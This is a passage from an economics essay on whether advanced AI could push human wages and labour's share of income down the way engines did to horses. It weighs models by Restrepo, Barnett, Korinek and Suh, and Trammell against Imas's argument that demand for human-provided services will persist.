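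The number of horses is therefore a poor guide to what might happen to people, because people do not have children to supply employers with workers. The price of a horse is more comparable to a person's wage, because it depended on what the horse's work was worth. That price collapsed while most farms still used horses.

### Leontief's forecast

Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, thought that human labour would lose its value as the horse's had. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) uses the tractor to criticise the usual measure of labour productivity, output divided by hours of work. If a farm replaces half of its horses with a tractor and harvests as much as before, output per horse doubles, but the farmer has less use for horses. High output per worker could likewise hide a fall in the value of human labour.

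In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), Leontief predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, as horses had in farming. He thought that nineteenth-century technology had made labour more important and so helped to spread income widely, but that computers and robots were making it less important (*Technological Advance, Economic Growth, and the Distribution of Income*). He also worried that displaced workers would have less to spend. Shorter working weeks had eased this problem in the past, but by 1982 the working week had stopped getting shorter, as he noted that year in Scientific American (*The Distribution of Work and Income*).

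American unemployment rose above 10 per cent that year, so the forecast seemed plausible. The next year Leontief wrote of technological unemployment that "this time it will not retreat" (quoted in Hagemann, *Leontief and his German period*). But unemployment soon fell and has been far below its 1982 peak for most of the time since. Typical real wages grew slowly but did not collapse.

Leontief was wrong about the computers and robots of his time, which took over particular tasks and left people plenty of others. But he could still be right about later machines. Anyone who saw the first railways and predicted the end of the horse would have been wrong for most of a century, until engines could do nearly all of a horse's work. A pessimist could defend any failed forecast this way, so a better test is whether machines can do most human work, and at what cost.

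### How a machine's cost limits the wage

An employer keeps a person on a task only while the wage per unit of output is below the machine's cost per unit. This sets an upper limit on the wage:

highest wage = machine's hourly cost × (worker's hourly output / machine's hourly output)

If a machine that costs $2 an hour does as much work as a person, no employer will pay a person more than $2 an hour for that work. The limit falls to $1 if the machine does twice as much as a person, and rises to $10 if it does a fifth as much. The machine's cost has to include checking its work and correcting its mistakes, which may cost much more than running it.

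The limit can fall quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a limit of $40 an hour would drop to about $3 after one year and 24 cents after two. The limit for real jobs will not fall in exactly this way, because the costs of supervision and robots fall more slowly than the cost of computing. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

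Employers also need access to enough machines. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million copies of a leading AI agent at once. Running day and night, each would work about four times the hours of a full-time employee. Even if every agent matched a person, which they do only for some work, together they would equal between 140 and 720 million workers, compared with the more than 3 billion workers in the world. While AI is this scarce, its owners will use it where it earns most and leave other work to people.

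### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often reply to fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo. It holds that people can gain by specialising and trading even if one of them is better at everything. Here is an example with a machine that is better than a person at two tasks:

| In one hour | Reports written | Rooms cleaned |
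|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 2 |
| Machine | 100 | 4 |

Each room the machine cleans means 25 fewer reports, while each room the person cleans means only half a report fewer. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cleaning.

When machines are scarce, a person's comparative advantage can be worth a lot. If a machine's owner can earn $10 an hour by having it write reports, the owner won't let it clean for less. A machine that cleans four rooms an hour would then cost $2.50 a room, so a person who cleans two rooms an hour can earn up to $5. But if manufacturers build enough machines to bring the price of a machine-hour down to $2, a room costs 50 cents and the person can earn at most $1 an hour. The person still has a comparative advantage and can still find work, but can't live on the pay if they need $4 an hour for food and rent.

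Horses kept a comparative advantage in some farm work, such as weeding between rows of crops, long after tractors could plough. This didn't help them once their work was worth less than their upkeep. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the same point about people. The theory of comparative advantage implies that both sides gain from trade, but not that either gains enough to live on.

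Tabarrok (2025) is more hopeful. He argues in *What About The Horses?* that AI is a poor substitute for people because its advantage varies so much between tasks, whereas engines were far better than horses at almost everything. He points out that even workers with and without degrees are imperfect substitutes for each other, and that AI differs from people much more than these two groups differ from each other.

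Being an imperfect substitute for people does not stop a machine from lowering their wages. The machine in the example above replaces 100 people at writing reports but only two at cleaning, and it can still push the wage down to $1. Early tractors were imperfect substitutes for horses too. Tabarrok accepts that wages could fall if AI made the things that people produce cheap enough.

Tabarrok's second argument, that new technology makes workers more productive if they can use it, is better. A farmer could drive a tractor, but a horse could not. AI may similarly let one person run a research laboratory or a company staffed by machines. This will raise wages as long as the person adds something that another machine could not add more cheaply. Tabarrok's worst case is that robots with roughly human abilities replace many workers but do little to speed up technological progress or raise incomes.

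### Would lower wages buy less?

Lower wages don't necessarily make workers poorer, because the same machines may also make everything cheaper. If a meal takes 15 minutes of machine time and a machine-hour costs $2, the meal costs 50 cents, and someone earning $2 an hour can buy four meals with an hour's pay. If the price of a machine-hour drops to 20 cents, the wage falls to 20 cents and the meal to 5 cents, so an hour's pay still buys four meals.

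The result changes if the meal also needs 30 cents' worth of land. The meal then costs 80 cents at first, and an hour's pay buys two and a half meals. After machines become ten times cheaper, the meal costs 35 cents and an hour's pay buys just over half a meal. If the owners of data centres want the same land, its price may rise and make food even less affordable.

Much of the disagreement between Restrepo and Barnett depends on scarce resources like this. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do any useful work with enough computing power. He assumes that computing power grows without limit. In his model, the economy eventually automates all the "bottleneck" work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science. Some "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or live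 performance, may stay with people.

A worker who competes with AI in this economy earns:

wage = output from one unit of computing × units of computing needed to replace the worker

People whose work nobody automates earn less than it would cost to automate that work, because otherwise it would be worth automating. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's argument that most jobs may not be important enough to automate. That might protect the jobs, but it would not make their pay rise.

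Labour's share of income is at most 50 per cent if there is just enough computing to replace every worker once, at most 10 per cent if there is enough to replace everyone nine times, and at most 1 per cent if there is enough to do so 99 times. The share therefore tends to zero as computing grows, even if nobody's wage falls.

It is hard to say how close this is. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. All existing computers together would then match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. But Epoch AI's estimate of tens of millions of agents suggests that AI may need far less computing than a brain does to replace a worker.

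Physical work could delay the result, because machines may need enormous amounts of computing for things that people find easy, such as moving around a cluttered room. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that people could then keep essential physical work, and with it a positive share of income, for a long time. They would keep it permanently only if computing stopped growing or no amount of it could replace them.

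Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If they earned less outside the zone than they would inside it, moving them in would increase the economy's output. But a competitive economy that already uses its workers efficiently cannot increase output by moving them.

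This argument works only if labour and computing are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to compete with AI companies for them. Restrepo accepts this, but thinks AI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that the total of wages and land rents would still rise, though a worker who owns no land could be worse off if wages fell.

Thompson and colleagues point out that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, so his result does not show that workers would gain by moving from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one. His result also concerns total wages, and some workers could lose heavily. Restrepo expects pay to change gradually if a shortage of computing power limits automation. If the limit is instead what AI can do, a worker's pay could drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do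 the last of the tasks that the worker can do.

### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

Barnett expects scarce resources to matter more. In a standard model of output, the wage is proportional to:

A × L^(a − 1) × K^b

A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers and K is the amount of other capital, such as factories and roads. The exponents a and b measure how much labour and capital contribute to output. If AI systems can do any job, adding them is equivalent to increasing L.

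In the short run, AI companies might add workers faster than anyone can build factories and roads. With a at 0.6 and b at 0.4, a tenfold increase in workers cuts the wage by 60 per cent if nothing else changes. Technology would have to become 2.5 times as productive to make up for this.

In the long run people can build more factories but cannot create more land. If land contributes 10 per cent of output, increasing both workers and capital tenfold cuts the wage by about 20 per cent, and increasing them a thousandfold cuts it by half. Doubling productivity would offset even the thousandfold increase. This effect could push a rich country's wages below subsistence only if workers and capital grew enormously after technology had almost stopped improving. Barnett argues that innovation must eventually reach physical limits, which is probably true but is little help in predicting the next few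 decades.

In an economy with only human workers, wages below subsistence would shrink the workforce until wages rose again. AI systems need electricity and maintenance instead of food, so competition from them could hold human wages below what a person needs to live. In January 2025 Barnett guessed there was a one-in-three chance of this within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. The 20-year figure depends mainly on the short-run shortage of factories and infrastructure. Barnett thinks faster innovation could instead keep wages rising for many years after AGI.

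### The race between automation and investment

Wages may also collapse well before machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat all work as a set of basic tasks that machines gradually become able to do, from the simplest to the most complex. In their model, one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker. If machines can do 90 per cent of tasks and production needs all tasks in equal amounts, the automated tasks require nine units of capital per worker. With fewer, some people have to work on automated tasks in direct competition with machines, and every worker's wage falls to the return on one unit of capital.

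Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 61 per cent of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital per worker. If nobody invested in more capital, their equations would give these results:

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 70% | 119 | 83 | 46% |
| 80% | 131 | 44 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 | 18% |

Wages fall by nearly two-thirds even though 18 per cent of tasks still need people. More investment can prevent this by making labour scarce again. The result therefore depends on how fast investment grows relative to automation, much as in Allen's account of British wages after 1800.

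Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race:

- If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages rise nearly as fast.
- If machines learn every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and collapse before automation is complete. The economy eventually grows by 18 per cent a year.
- If machines learn every task within five years, wages collapse after about three.
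- If AI quickly automates many tasks but others remain difficult, wages collapse and then begin to recover after about nine years, once investment has caught up.

In the last case the collapse in wages is temporary, but nine years is a long time to live on much lower pay. When Korinek and Suh add a scarce resource to the first case, such as minerals, which accounts for 10 per cent of output, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. Better technology could offset this, and they find that using AI for research raises wages along with other incomes.

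Less complete automation has milder effects. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output is 32 per cent higher by 2030. Wages for cognitive work are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations grow faster. This scenario differs from Korinek and Suh's simulations mainly in that many jobs still need people.

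### How much human work would be left?

Albrecht notes that the price of a cup of coffee helps pay the barista, the roaster, the lorry driver, the farmer and the people who built the lorry. Demand for labour would fall to zero only if human work disappeared from every stage of making everything that people buy, which Albrecht thinks is very unlikely.

He imagines that AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy, and that people spend the other 15 per cent on things such as elder care and skilled trades. If human labour makes up at least 30 per cent of the cost of these things, labour's share of all spending is at least:

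0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5 per cent

The arithmetic is correct, but Albrecht assumes that the 15 per cent survives. If labour's share fell from 60 per cent to 4.5 per cent, total output would have to rise more than 13-fold to keep labour income from falling.

Zero is also too strict a test, because even horses never reached it. Farms still had nearly 3 million horses and mules in 1960, and in 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses, almost all for recreation. Horses kept the few roles that specifically required a horse but lost the great majority of their old work.

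Albrecht's evidence from the past is more useful. In American industries that buy a lot of software, 67 per cent of the value added goes to workers, compared with 55 per cent in industries that buy little. Cheap software has therefore not driven people out of the industries that use it most. But this software mostly needed skilled people to operate it, so the figures are weaker evidence about AI that can do the operator's work too.

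### What people have that horses did not

Brynjolfsson and McAfee list several advantages that people have over horses. The most important for income is that people can own things. If machines do most of the work, most of the income goes to the people who own them. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much richer through investments and other income even as their wages collapse. Their company works on automating labour, so they have a stake in this view.

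Owning assets does not protect people's wages, but it does protect their incomes, though only in proportion to what they own. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's estimate that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5 per cent of the wealth. If this half earned a third of all wages and labour's share of national income fell from 60 per cent to 5 per cent, its income would fall by about 40 per cent even if national output doubled. Output would have to reach about 3.4 times its original level for the poorer half to break even.

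Governments could share the gains from AI more widely. Alaska puts part of its oil revenue into a fund that pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,884 in 2014. Restrepo suggests treating computing power similarly, as a public resource. Unlike horses, people can vote for such policies, or revolt if they do not get them. But Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies might gain enough political power to resist these policies.

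Voters can also protect wages directly, although a minimum wage would not be enough. If the law requires employers to pay $10 an hour and a machine does the same work for $2, they will use the machine. A tax of $8 on each machine-hour would remove the machine's price advantage but make goods more expensive. Korinek and Suh find that reserving enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest, could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. Slowing automation could also raise wages considerably, but the economy would lose a growing share of its possible output.

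People can also learn new kinds of work far more readily than horses could, which helped farm workers' children. This ability protects wages only if machines cannot learn the new work just as quickly. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly combine old tasks in new ways. Someone who writes instructions for an AI system, for example, has to decide what result to aim for, describe it, read the answer and judge whether to try again. An AI that could already do each of these tasks could probably do the new job from the start.

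Finally, people, unlike horses, are customers as well as workers. Tabarrok expects them to spend much of what AI saves them on things that people make or do. But horses lost their work in the twentieth century even though demand for transport grew enormously, because customers wanted to travel and did not mind whether a horse or an engine moved them. Customers' spending supports wages only when they want something that machines cannot provide as well or as cheaply, or specifically want a person to provide it.

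## What would people still be paid to do?

Imas opens *What will be scarce?* with the case of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making to save labour, then reversed the decision and hired more baristas for each store. Its chief executive concluded that customers stayed longer because of details such as handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and good seats. Machines can already make good coffee, so Imas infers that customers were paying partly for the people, although one of those details, good seating, doesn't depend on baristas.

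The "relational sector" is Imas's term for the part of the economy that sells goods and services customers value partly because a person provides them. It includes live music and hand-made clothes, as well as much larger fields such as teaching, nursing, childcare, therapy and hospitality.

He expects workers to move into this sector for the same reasons they left farming. One is rising incomes, which Comin and colleagues found caused most of the past movement of workers between sectors. Suppose a household spends $80 on goods that AI can make and $20 on human service. If AI halves the price of the goods, the household can buy everything it bought before for $60, so it is in effect $40 richer. If it spends $10 of that on more human service, that service's share of its budget rises from 20 to 30 per cent. The Baumol effect would add to the shift towards human service.

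Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, and that owners of land, energy and computing power may take a lot of the income. He claims only that demand for human service will keep labour's share substantial. He limits the argument to rich countries and calls it "a big if" whether machines will be able to make nearly everything else.

### What richer households buy

In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth. Imas points out that the ratio was much higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education, so these took up a larger share of the richer households' budgets. Some of this difference has little to do with a taste for human service. For example, richer households are larger on average, and more of them have children to educate.

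Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, used data on all consumer spending and found that richer households spend relatively more on labour-intensive goods and services. Growth should therefore raise the labour share, as more households become rich enough to spend this way. But the American labour share fell over the period he studied. Hubmer attributes the fall to technology, which reduced the labour used in production by more than the shift in spending increased it.

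Neither finding shows why rich people buy these things. One family may hire a tutor because it wants a person to take an interest in its child, while another may only want its child to pass an exam. Once a machine teaches equally well for less money, only the first family will keep its tutor.

Imas's figure for the size of the sector has the same problem. He says these fields employ nearly 50 million Americans, but that count includes people whose customers would happily accept a machine, as well as hospital staff who process bills and never meet a patient.

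### Experiments with T-shirts and prints

Imas thinks demand for relational goods will be hard to satisfy however rich everyone gets, because people want some things more when others want them and cannot have them.

Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested this with 118 people and a custom T-shirt that participants could not easily get anywhere else. In some sessions everyone could try to buy one. In others the experimenter rolled a die to exclude one to three people from each group of four to eight. Everyone who was allowed to buy wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter drew a price at random. Anyone who had offered more than that price bought a shirt at the price drawn, so nobody could gain by understating what it was worth to them. The median offer was $5 when some people were excluded and $2.50 when nobody was.

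In a second experiment, 274 people took part in auctions for a single shirt. Excluding people at random raised the average bid by 78 cents, even though the remaining bidders faced less competition. Excluding the people who wanted the shirt least had a smaller effect, which supports the idea that bidders enjoyed having what somebody else wanted.

These participants were not paying for human work, since the shirt was the same in every session. Imas makes that connection with a newer study, done with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints. Some participants learned that a person had made the print and others that AI had been involved. Being the only copy instead of one of many added 44 per cent to the value of human work and 21 per cent to the value of AI work. A $50 print would rise to $72 in the first case and $60.50 in the second. Imas's explanation is that people assume AI can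 always make another. (In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put it more strongly and said that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints.)

The print study is reasonable evidence that human artists can charge more for rare work, but much weaker evidence about the occupations that employ most people. A patient does not usually value a nurse more because other patients have no nurse. Imas's case for nurses and teachers depends on their attention, judgement and warmth, and neither the T-shirt experiments nor the print study tested how much people would pay for those.

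Other research on creative work has had mixed results. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, found that people preferred art labelled as human-made, even when the alternative was made by a human artist with some help from AI. According to Columbia Business School, participants valued art labelled as AI-made 62 per cent less.

But people may say they prefer human work and then not pay more for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 people assess a short story. Those who believed AI had written it rated it lower, but they were willing to give up as much to read the ending as the other participants.

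Human-made work can do worse in real markets than in experiments. In December 2022, one online image marketplace began to accept AI-made images and required sellers to label them. Samuel Goldberg studied more than 3.2 million images and 62,000 sellers there and found that human-made images lost ground, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Many buyers just need a picture for a website or brochure, so this market is probably a hard test of Imas's argument, but much paid creative work is of this kind.

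### Trammell's objection

The fullest objection to Imas is Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell. He begins with the case for Imas's view. People can have more and more machine-made goods, but the hours of human service are limited. If people eventually tire of the goods, they will spend nearly everything on the service, and the labour share could approach 100 per cent.

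Trammell writes a person's satisfaction as:

N × (1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human service. N is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods could give, however many the person had. Prices depend on how much satisfaction a little more of each would add, which is e^(−K/N) for goods and e^(−L) for service.

Suppose that machines make all the goods without any human help and that L stays at 1. The labour share is then the share of spending that goes on human service, and it depends on what happens to the ceiling:

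| Machine-made goods (K) | Labour share if N stays at 10 | Labour share if N grows as fast as K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 20 | 12% | 5% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

If the ceiling stays at 10, people get more of the same goods. Eventually an extra one is worth almost nothing to them, so its price collapses and they spend their money on human service instead. The ceiling rises when inventors create goods that no quantity of the old ones could replace. If it rises as fast as output, people never tire of machine-made goods, and the share of their money they spend on human service keeps shrinking.

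Trammell thinks history looks more like the last column. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who expects people to end up with all the horses, cheese and yurts they could want, and to spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later people are far richer, but they spend almost none of their income on singers, because they can also buy cars and smartphones. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1 per cent of GDP, and wages in the sector come to less than 0.6 per cent of GDP.

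This is why Trammell distrusts comparisons between rich and poor households. At any one time the rich spend more on human performers, and he thinks this has been true since the Dark Ages. Such a comparison shows what people would buy if their incomes rose but the goods and services on sale stayed the same. Over a century, new ones also appear. A medieval lord who wanted music at dinner had to keep musicians, but a modern family with a higher real income than his can play a recording.

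Inventors could also create new human services, but Trammell argues that these are limited to what people can do, while superintelligent machines could make an almost unlimited range of goods. He doubts that being human would protect workers much by itself. Coca-Cola has always been the only company that could make Coke, yet Coke's share of American soft-drink sales fell from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent today as other drinks appeared. He grants that sport may be an exception, since people pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers play.

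Trammell's other main argument is that watching a play or talking to a therapist uses up hours the customer could spend on something else, and those alternatives will keep improving. He expects that rich people who prefer driverless taxis would not take a taxi with a driver even if it were free.

Customers' time also limits how many jobs personal attention could support. If 100 adults each wanted two hours of one-to-one service a day, they would need 1,400 hours of work a week, or 35 full-time jobs. If they were served in groups of 20, they would need fewer than two. This limit doesn't apply to cooking and tailoring, because the customer need not be there, or to looking after children and nursing the very ill, who may need someone all day.

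Trammell concludes that the preference for human service will probably slow the fall in labour's share of income but not reverse it, and that the share will eventually approach zero. Even so, he thinks real wages could well rise after full automation, though he also describes ways they could collapse.

### Imas's reply

Imas says performers are the wrong example. A doctor now spends much of the day on insurance forms and phone calls. If AI did all of that, patients might still pay for a person to explain a diagnosis and support them through it, and the job would become more relational. Trammell accepts that if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational, the relational sector's share of spending may have risen a great deal.

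That concession supports Imas's argument less than it seems to. Spending on medicine grew when only people could practise it, so the growth shows that patients wanted treatment, but not necessarily that they wanted it from a human.

Imas expects spending to move back towards things with a visible human maker once machine-made goods are cheap enough and incomes are high enough. The decline of craftsmen also seems to count against this, since people stopped buying from weavers and cabinetmakers as they got richer. He replies that most households were still poor enough to choose a machine-made shirt at a small fraction of the price of a handmade one.

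This is plausible for the very rich, but hand-made shirts, for example, have never become cheap for ordinary workers in the way that machine-made ones have. That is because if a tailor on an average wage spends ten hours making a shirt, an average worker has to work about ten hours to pay for it, however productive the rest of the economy becomes. People with a large income from investments would find the shirts easier to afford, and so would other workers if tailors' pay fell behind theirs.

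Imas also argues that medieval lords are weaker evidence than today's rich people, who already have a huge choice of automated goods and still spend heavily on human service. Trammell answers that they do so only because nobody has yet invented the machine-made things they would like better, a claim that today's spending data can neither confirm nor rule out.

New goods have not always been bad for labour. *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences* (Struck and Velic, 2019) explains labour's large share of income over the centuries with a model in which demand keeps moving towards more sophisticated goods. Making smartphones still required human labour, as making yurts had. Trammell's objection applies fully only when machines can invent and make the new goods by themselves, so it is more convincing about the distant future than about the next ten or twenty years.

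Even then, the labour share depends heavily on how fast new goods raise the ceiling. In Trammell's formula, if machine output rises a hundredfold from 10 to 1,000 but the ceiling rises only tenfold to 100, the labour share ends up at 89 per cent. To keep it from rising that high, new goods would have to raise the ceiling nearly as fast as machines increase output, and nobody knows whether they will.

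### Who could afford human service?

If human service were the only paid work left, labour's share of income would equal the share of total spending that went to it. Suppose output rises from 100 to 500 and people spend 12 per cent of it on human service. Workers would receive 60, the same amount as when they received 60 per cent of 100. The cost of machines would limit wages less in this work than elsewhere, because customers would not see a machine as a substitute. But people who lost other jobs would crowd into it and could push pay down.

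Most of the customers might be owners of capital, and some readers of Imas's essay doubted that a small group of them could keep everyone else employed. Imas had examined an extreme version of this problem in an earlier essay. If workers spend everything they earn and owners spend a fixed amount, then:

output = owners' spending / (1 − labour share)

Suppose workers spend all their wages and owners spend 40. With a labour share of 60 per cent, output is 100. If the labour share falls to 20 per cent and owners still spend 40, output falls to 50 because people buy less, even though factories could make far more. Owners would have to double their spending to 80 to keep output at 100.

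Imas thinks such a "demand collapse" is unlikely, partly because the wish to outdo other people is hard to satisfy. For demand to collapse, owners would also have to stop investing, which would be strange when new data centres and robots were very profitable.

However, investment could prevent a collapse without creating much work. If robots build the data centres, an owner who puts all his profits into more data centres keeps output high but pays almost nobody. In the interview, Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares rather than spending it on instructors and dancers. Imas answered that returns on investment may fall as capital becomes plentiful, which would encourage owners to spend more. He added that rich industrialists have historically ended up spending their fortunes, for example on libraries. Trammell was less sure, because people who never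 lose interest in accumulating wealth save the most and so may own most of it in the long run.

Output could also shrink if people save less. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes "Robots Are Us", a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation lowers wages, so people save less and the stock of capital shrinks. In the model, the generation that already owns capital gains from automation, but later generations are worse off.

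Governments could pay people to provide public services. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) treats the labour share as an average of the shares in public services and private business, weighted by their size. Suppose that workers receive 70 per cent of the income in public services and 50 per cent in private firms. If public services grow from 20 to 40 per cent of the economy, the overall labour share rises from 54 to 58 per cent. But as wages became a smaller part of national income, a government that relied on taxing them would have to find the money elsewhere, probably from owners of capital.

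Customers might pay more for human work without the workers earning more. Agencies that supply carers, for example, could keep the extra money. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) notes that women, migrants and people on low incomes do a disproportionate amount of care work.

### Countries that sell goods to richer ones

Imas is much less hopeful about developing countries that make standardised goods for rich ones. When American farm workers left the land, they could move to American cities where incomes were rising. If AI and robots let rich countries make their own clothes and electronics cheaply, a garment worker in a poorer country would lose a job, while most of the new spending on human services would be in rich countries. Most of these services, such as teaching a class or caring for an elderly person, have to be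 done in the customer's country, though tourism and some online teaching are exceptions.

These countries could build up human services at home, but local customers would have less money once export earnings fell. Imas told Patel that a world where they lost their export markets and had no AI of their own "looks pretty bad". He thinks a better outcome is possible if cheap AI spreads widely. Nigeria took up mobile banking faster than Germany, and AI might similarly let poorer countries skip a stage of development.

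Trammell suggests that governments invest in the companies that gain from AI, through national funds or by helping citizens buy shares. If returns were very high and machine-made goods kept getting cheaper, even small savings could eventually buy a lot. That depends on having savings to begin with and on picking investments that capture the gains, which would be difficult if most of the profits went to a few private companies.

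### What evidence would help?

Imas himself says economists lack the data to settle this. He wants surveys that offer people different versions of the same service, such as a medical appointment run entirely by machines and one in which a doctor gives the diagnosis, and measure how much more they would pay for the doctor. Researchers could then estimate which jobs are relational instead of assuming that all nursing or teaching is.

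People may spend differently from how they say they would in surveys, as they did with the short story, so studies with real money matter more. In *Valuing AI Art*, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) registered such a study for June and July 2026, with auctions of artworks and mugs with poems on them. They tell some bidders whether a person or AI made the work. We would learn more about employment from similar tests with tutoring, therapy or home care, especially if researchers repeated them as the machines improved and people got used to them.

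Trammell's argument is about how spending changes over time, so even good figures of this kind would not test it. Researchers could instead compare households that had the same real income in different decades. If the later households spent a smaller share on services where they valued the person, after allowing for changes in price, new machine-made goods were probably drawing their money away. A steady or rising share would favour Imas. Researchers cannot survey people about goods that nobody has invented yet, so this comparison may be the best test available.

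## How far can the comparison be used to forecast?

A historical case can show that an outcome is possible, but it is much harder to learn from it how likely that outcome is or how fast it will happen. The move out of farming shows that a country can lose nearly all the jobs in its largest occupation and still end up with more people in work at higher wages. What happened to the horses shows that a kind of labour every farm once needed can lose most of its value. We can't work out from either case how likely these outcomes are with AI.

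Deming and colleagues show that steam, electricity and farm machinery took decades to change the American workforce, and they conclude from this history that if AI disrupts the labour market, "its impact will unfold over many decades". The evidence shows that slow change is common, but it cannot rule out faster change. They themselves suspect that change has sped up recently, partly because the number of American retail sales workers fell by a quarter in ten years.

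### Why a few old cases give weak odds

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for estimating the chance that something will happen again:

chance = (times it happened + 1) / (times it could have happened + 2)

Suppose that workers eventually recovered from all six past waves of automation. Laplace's rule of succession then puts the chance that they will recover from a seventh at 7/8, or 88 per cent. But farms, factories and transport mechanised in the same countries over the same two centuries, often with the same engines, and the growth of one industry helped workers leave another. If the six waves amount to only two independent cases, the chance falls to 3/4, or 75 per cent.

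People also choose their cases knowing how they ended. Optimists cite farm workers, while pessimists cite horses. Someone who looked only at the hand-loom weavers, or ended the account in 1830, would draw a different lesson from the industrial revolution. Historical estimates can also change. When Crafts recalculated the Engels' pause with newer data, most of the fall in labour's share of income disappeared.

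The biggest weakness is that none of these machines could learn the work that displaced people moved to. Consider two theories. One is that displaced workers always find new work in the end. The other is that they find it only while machines cannot do the new work. Evidence changes the odds between the two theories in this way:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under the first theory / chance of the evidence under the second theory)

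Both theories predict that farm workers would recover, because a tractor could not type letters or assemble cars. If that outcome has a 90 per cent chance under both, the ratio of the two chances is 1, so neither farming nor another hundred cases like it would change the odds between the theories.

### Do the conditions that helped farm workers hold for AI?

Farming is more useful as a source of questions. Its outcome depended on at least five conditions:

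| Condition | In farming | With AI | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow spread | Farming's share of American workers fell by about a fifth each decade | Firms can start using it in days but may take years to reorganise | Partly |
| Automation in one sector | Tractors could not do factory or office work | The same model can do parts of most office jobs | No |
| Growing industries that needed people | Factories, shops, offices and professions all hired | Care, building and repair still need people, but many offices may need fewer | Partly, until robots improve |
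| Time for the young to train elsewhere | New trades usually lasted for a whole career | Nobody knows which office skills will still pay in ten years | Doubtful |
| Institutions that spread the gains | Schooling and political rights expanded | They exist, but much of the support they provide depends on wages | Depends on politics |

AI is spreading quickly by some measures, but generative AI helped with only about 3 per cent of American working hours in 2024. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected that share to reach 10 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2050. The median forecast for 2030 was 24 per cent if AI improves very rapidly. Even that pace would leave workers some time to adjust, though the share of hours worked with AI's help is a poor guide to how many people employers will need.

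The condition about other industries seems less likely to hold now than it did in 1900. As farming shrank, professional jobs such as manager, engineer, lawyer, teacher and doctor grew from less than 10 per cent of American employment in 1880 to about 45 per cent in 2024. AI may now take over much of the work that replaced farming.

Young people also get less warning than farmers' children did. A student who began a four-year computing degree in September 2022 chose it before ChatGPT came out and graduated into a weak job market for young developers in 2026.

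Governments could do more to help than they did in 1900. Of the economists in the survey, 72 per cent supported retraining for workers displaced by automation. They estimated that if AI progress is rapid, retraining would raise the share of adults in the labour force in 2030 by 1 percentage point. They expect that share to be 2.2 points lower with rapid progress than with slow progress, so retraining would offset about half of the difference.

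Two of the conditions may conflict. Slow change gives people time to retire or change jobs, but it may also weaken the political response. Imas told Patel that a sudden rise of 2 or 3 percentage points in unemployment would be a national emergency, and that governments acted fast in the pandemic. If people instead move into worse-paid jobs over twenty years, governments may never feel they have to act.

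### Ricardo, Keynes and later alarms

Economists have worried for two centuries about machines replacing workers. In 1821, David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery and gave an example to show how it could harm workers.

Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, imagines a businessman with £20,000. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends £13,000 a year on wages. His workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities, which leaves him £2,000 to live on. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. He is as rich as before, but after he takes his usual £2,000, only £5,500 is left for wages, so he can employ fewer than half as many people.

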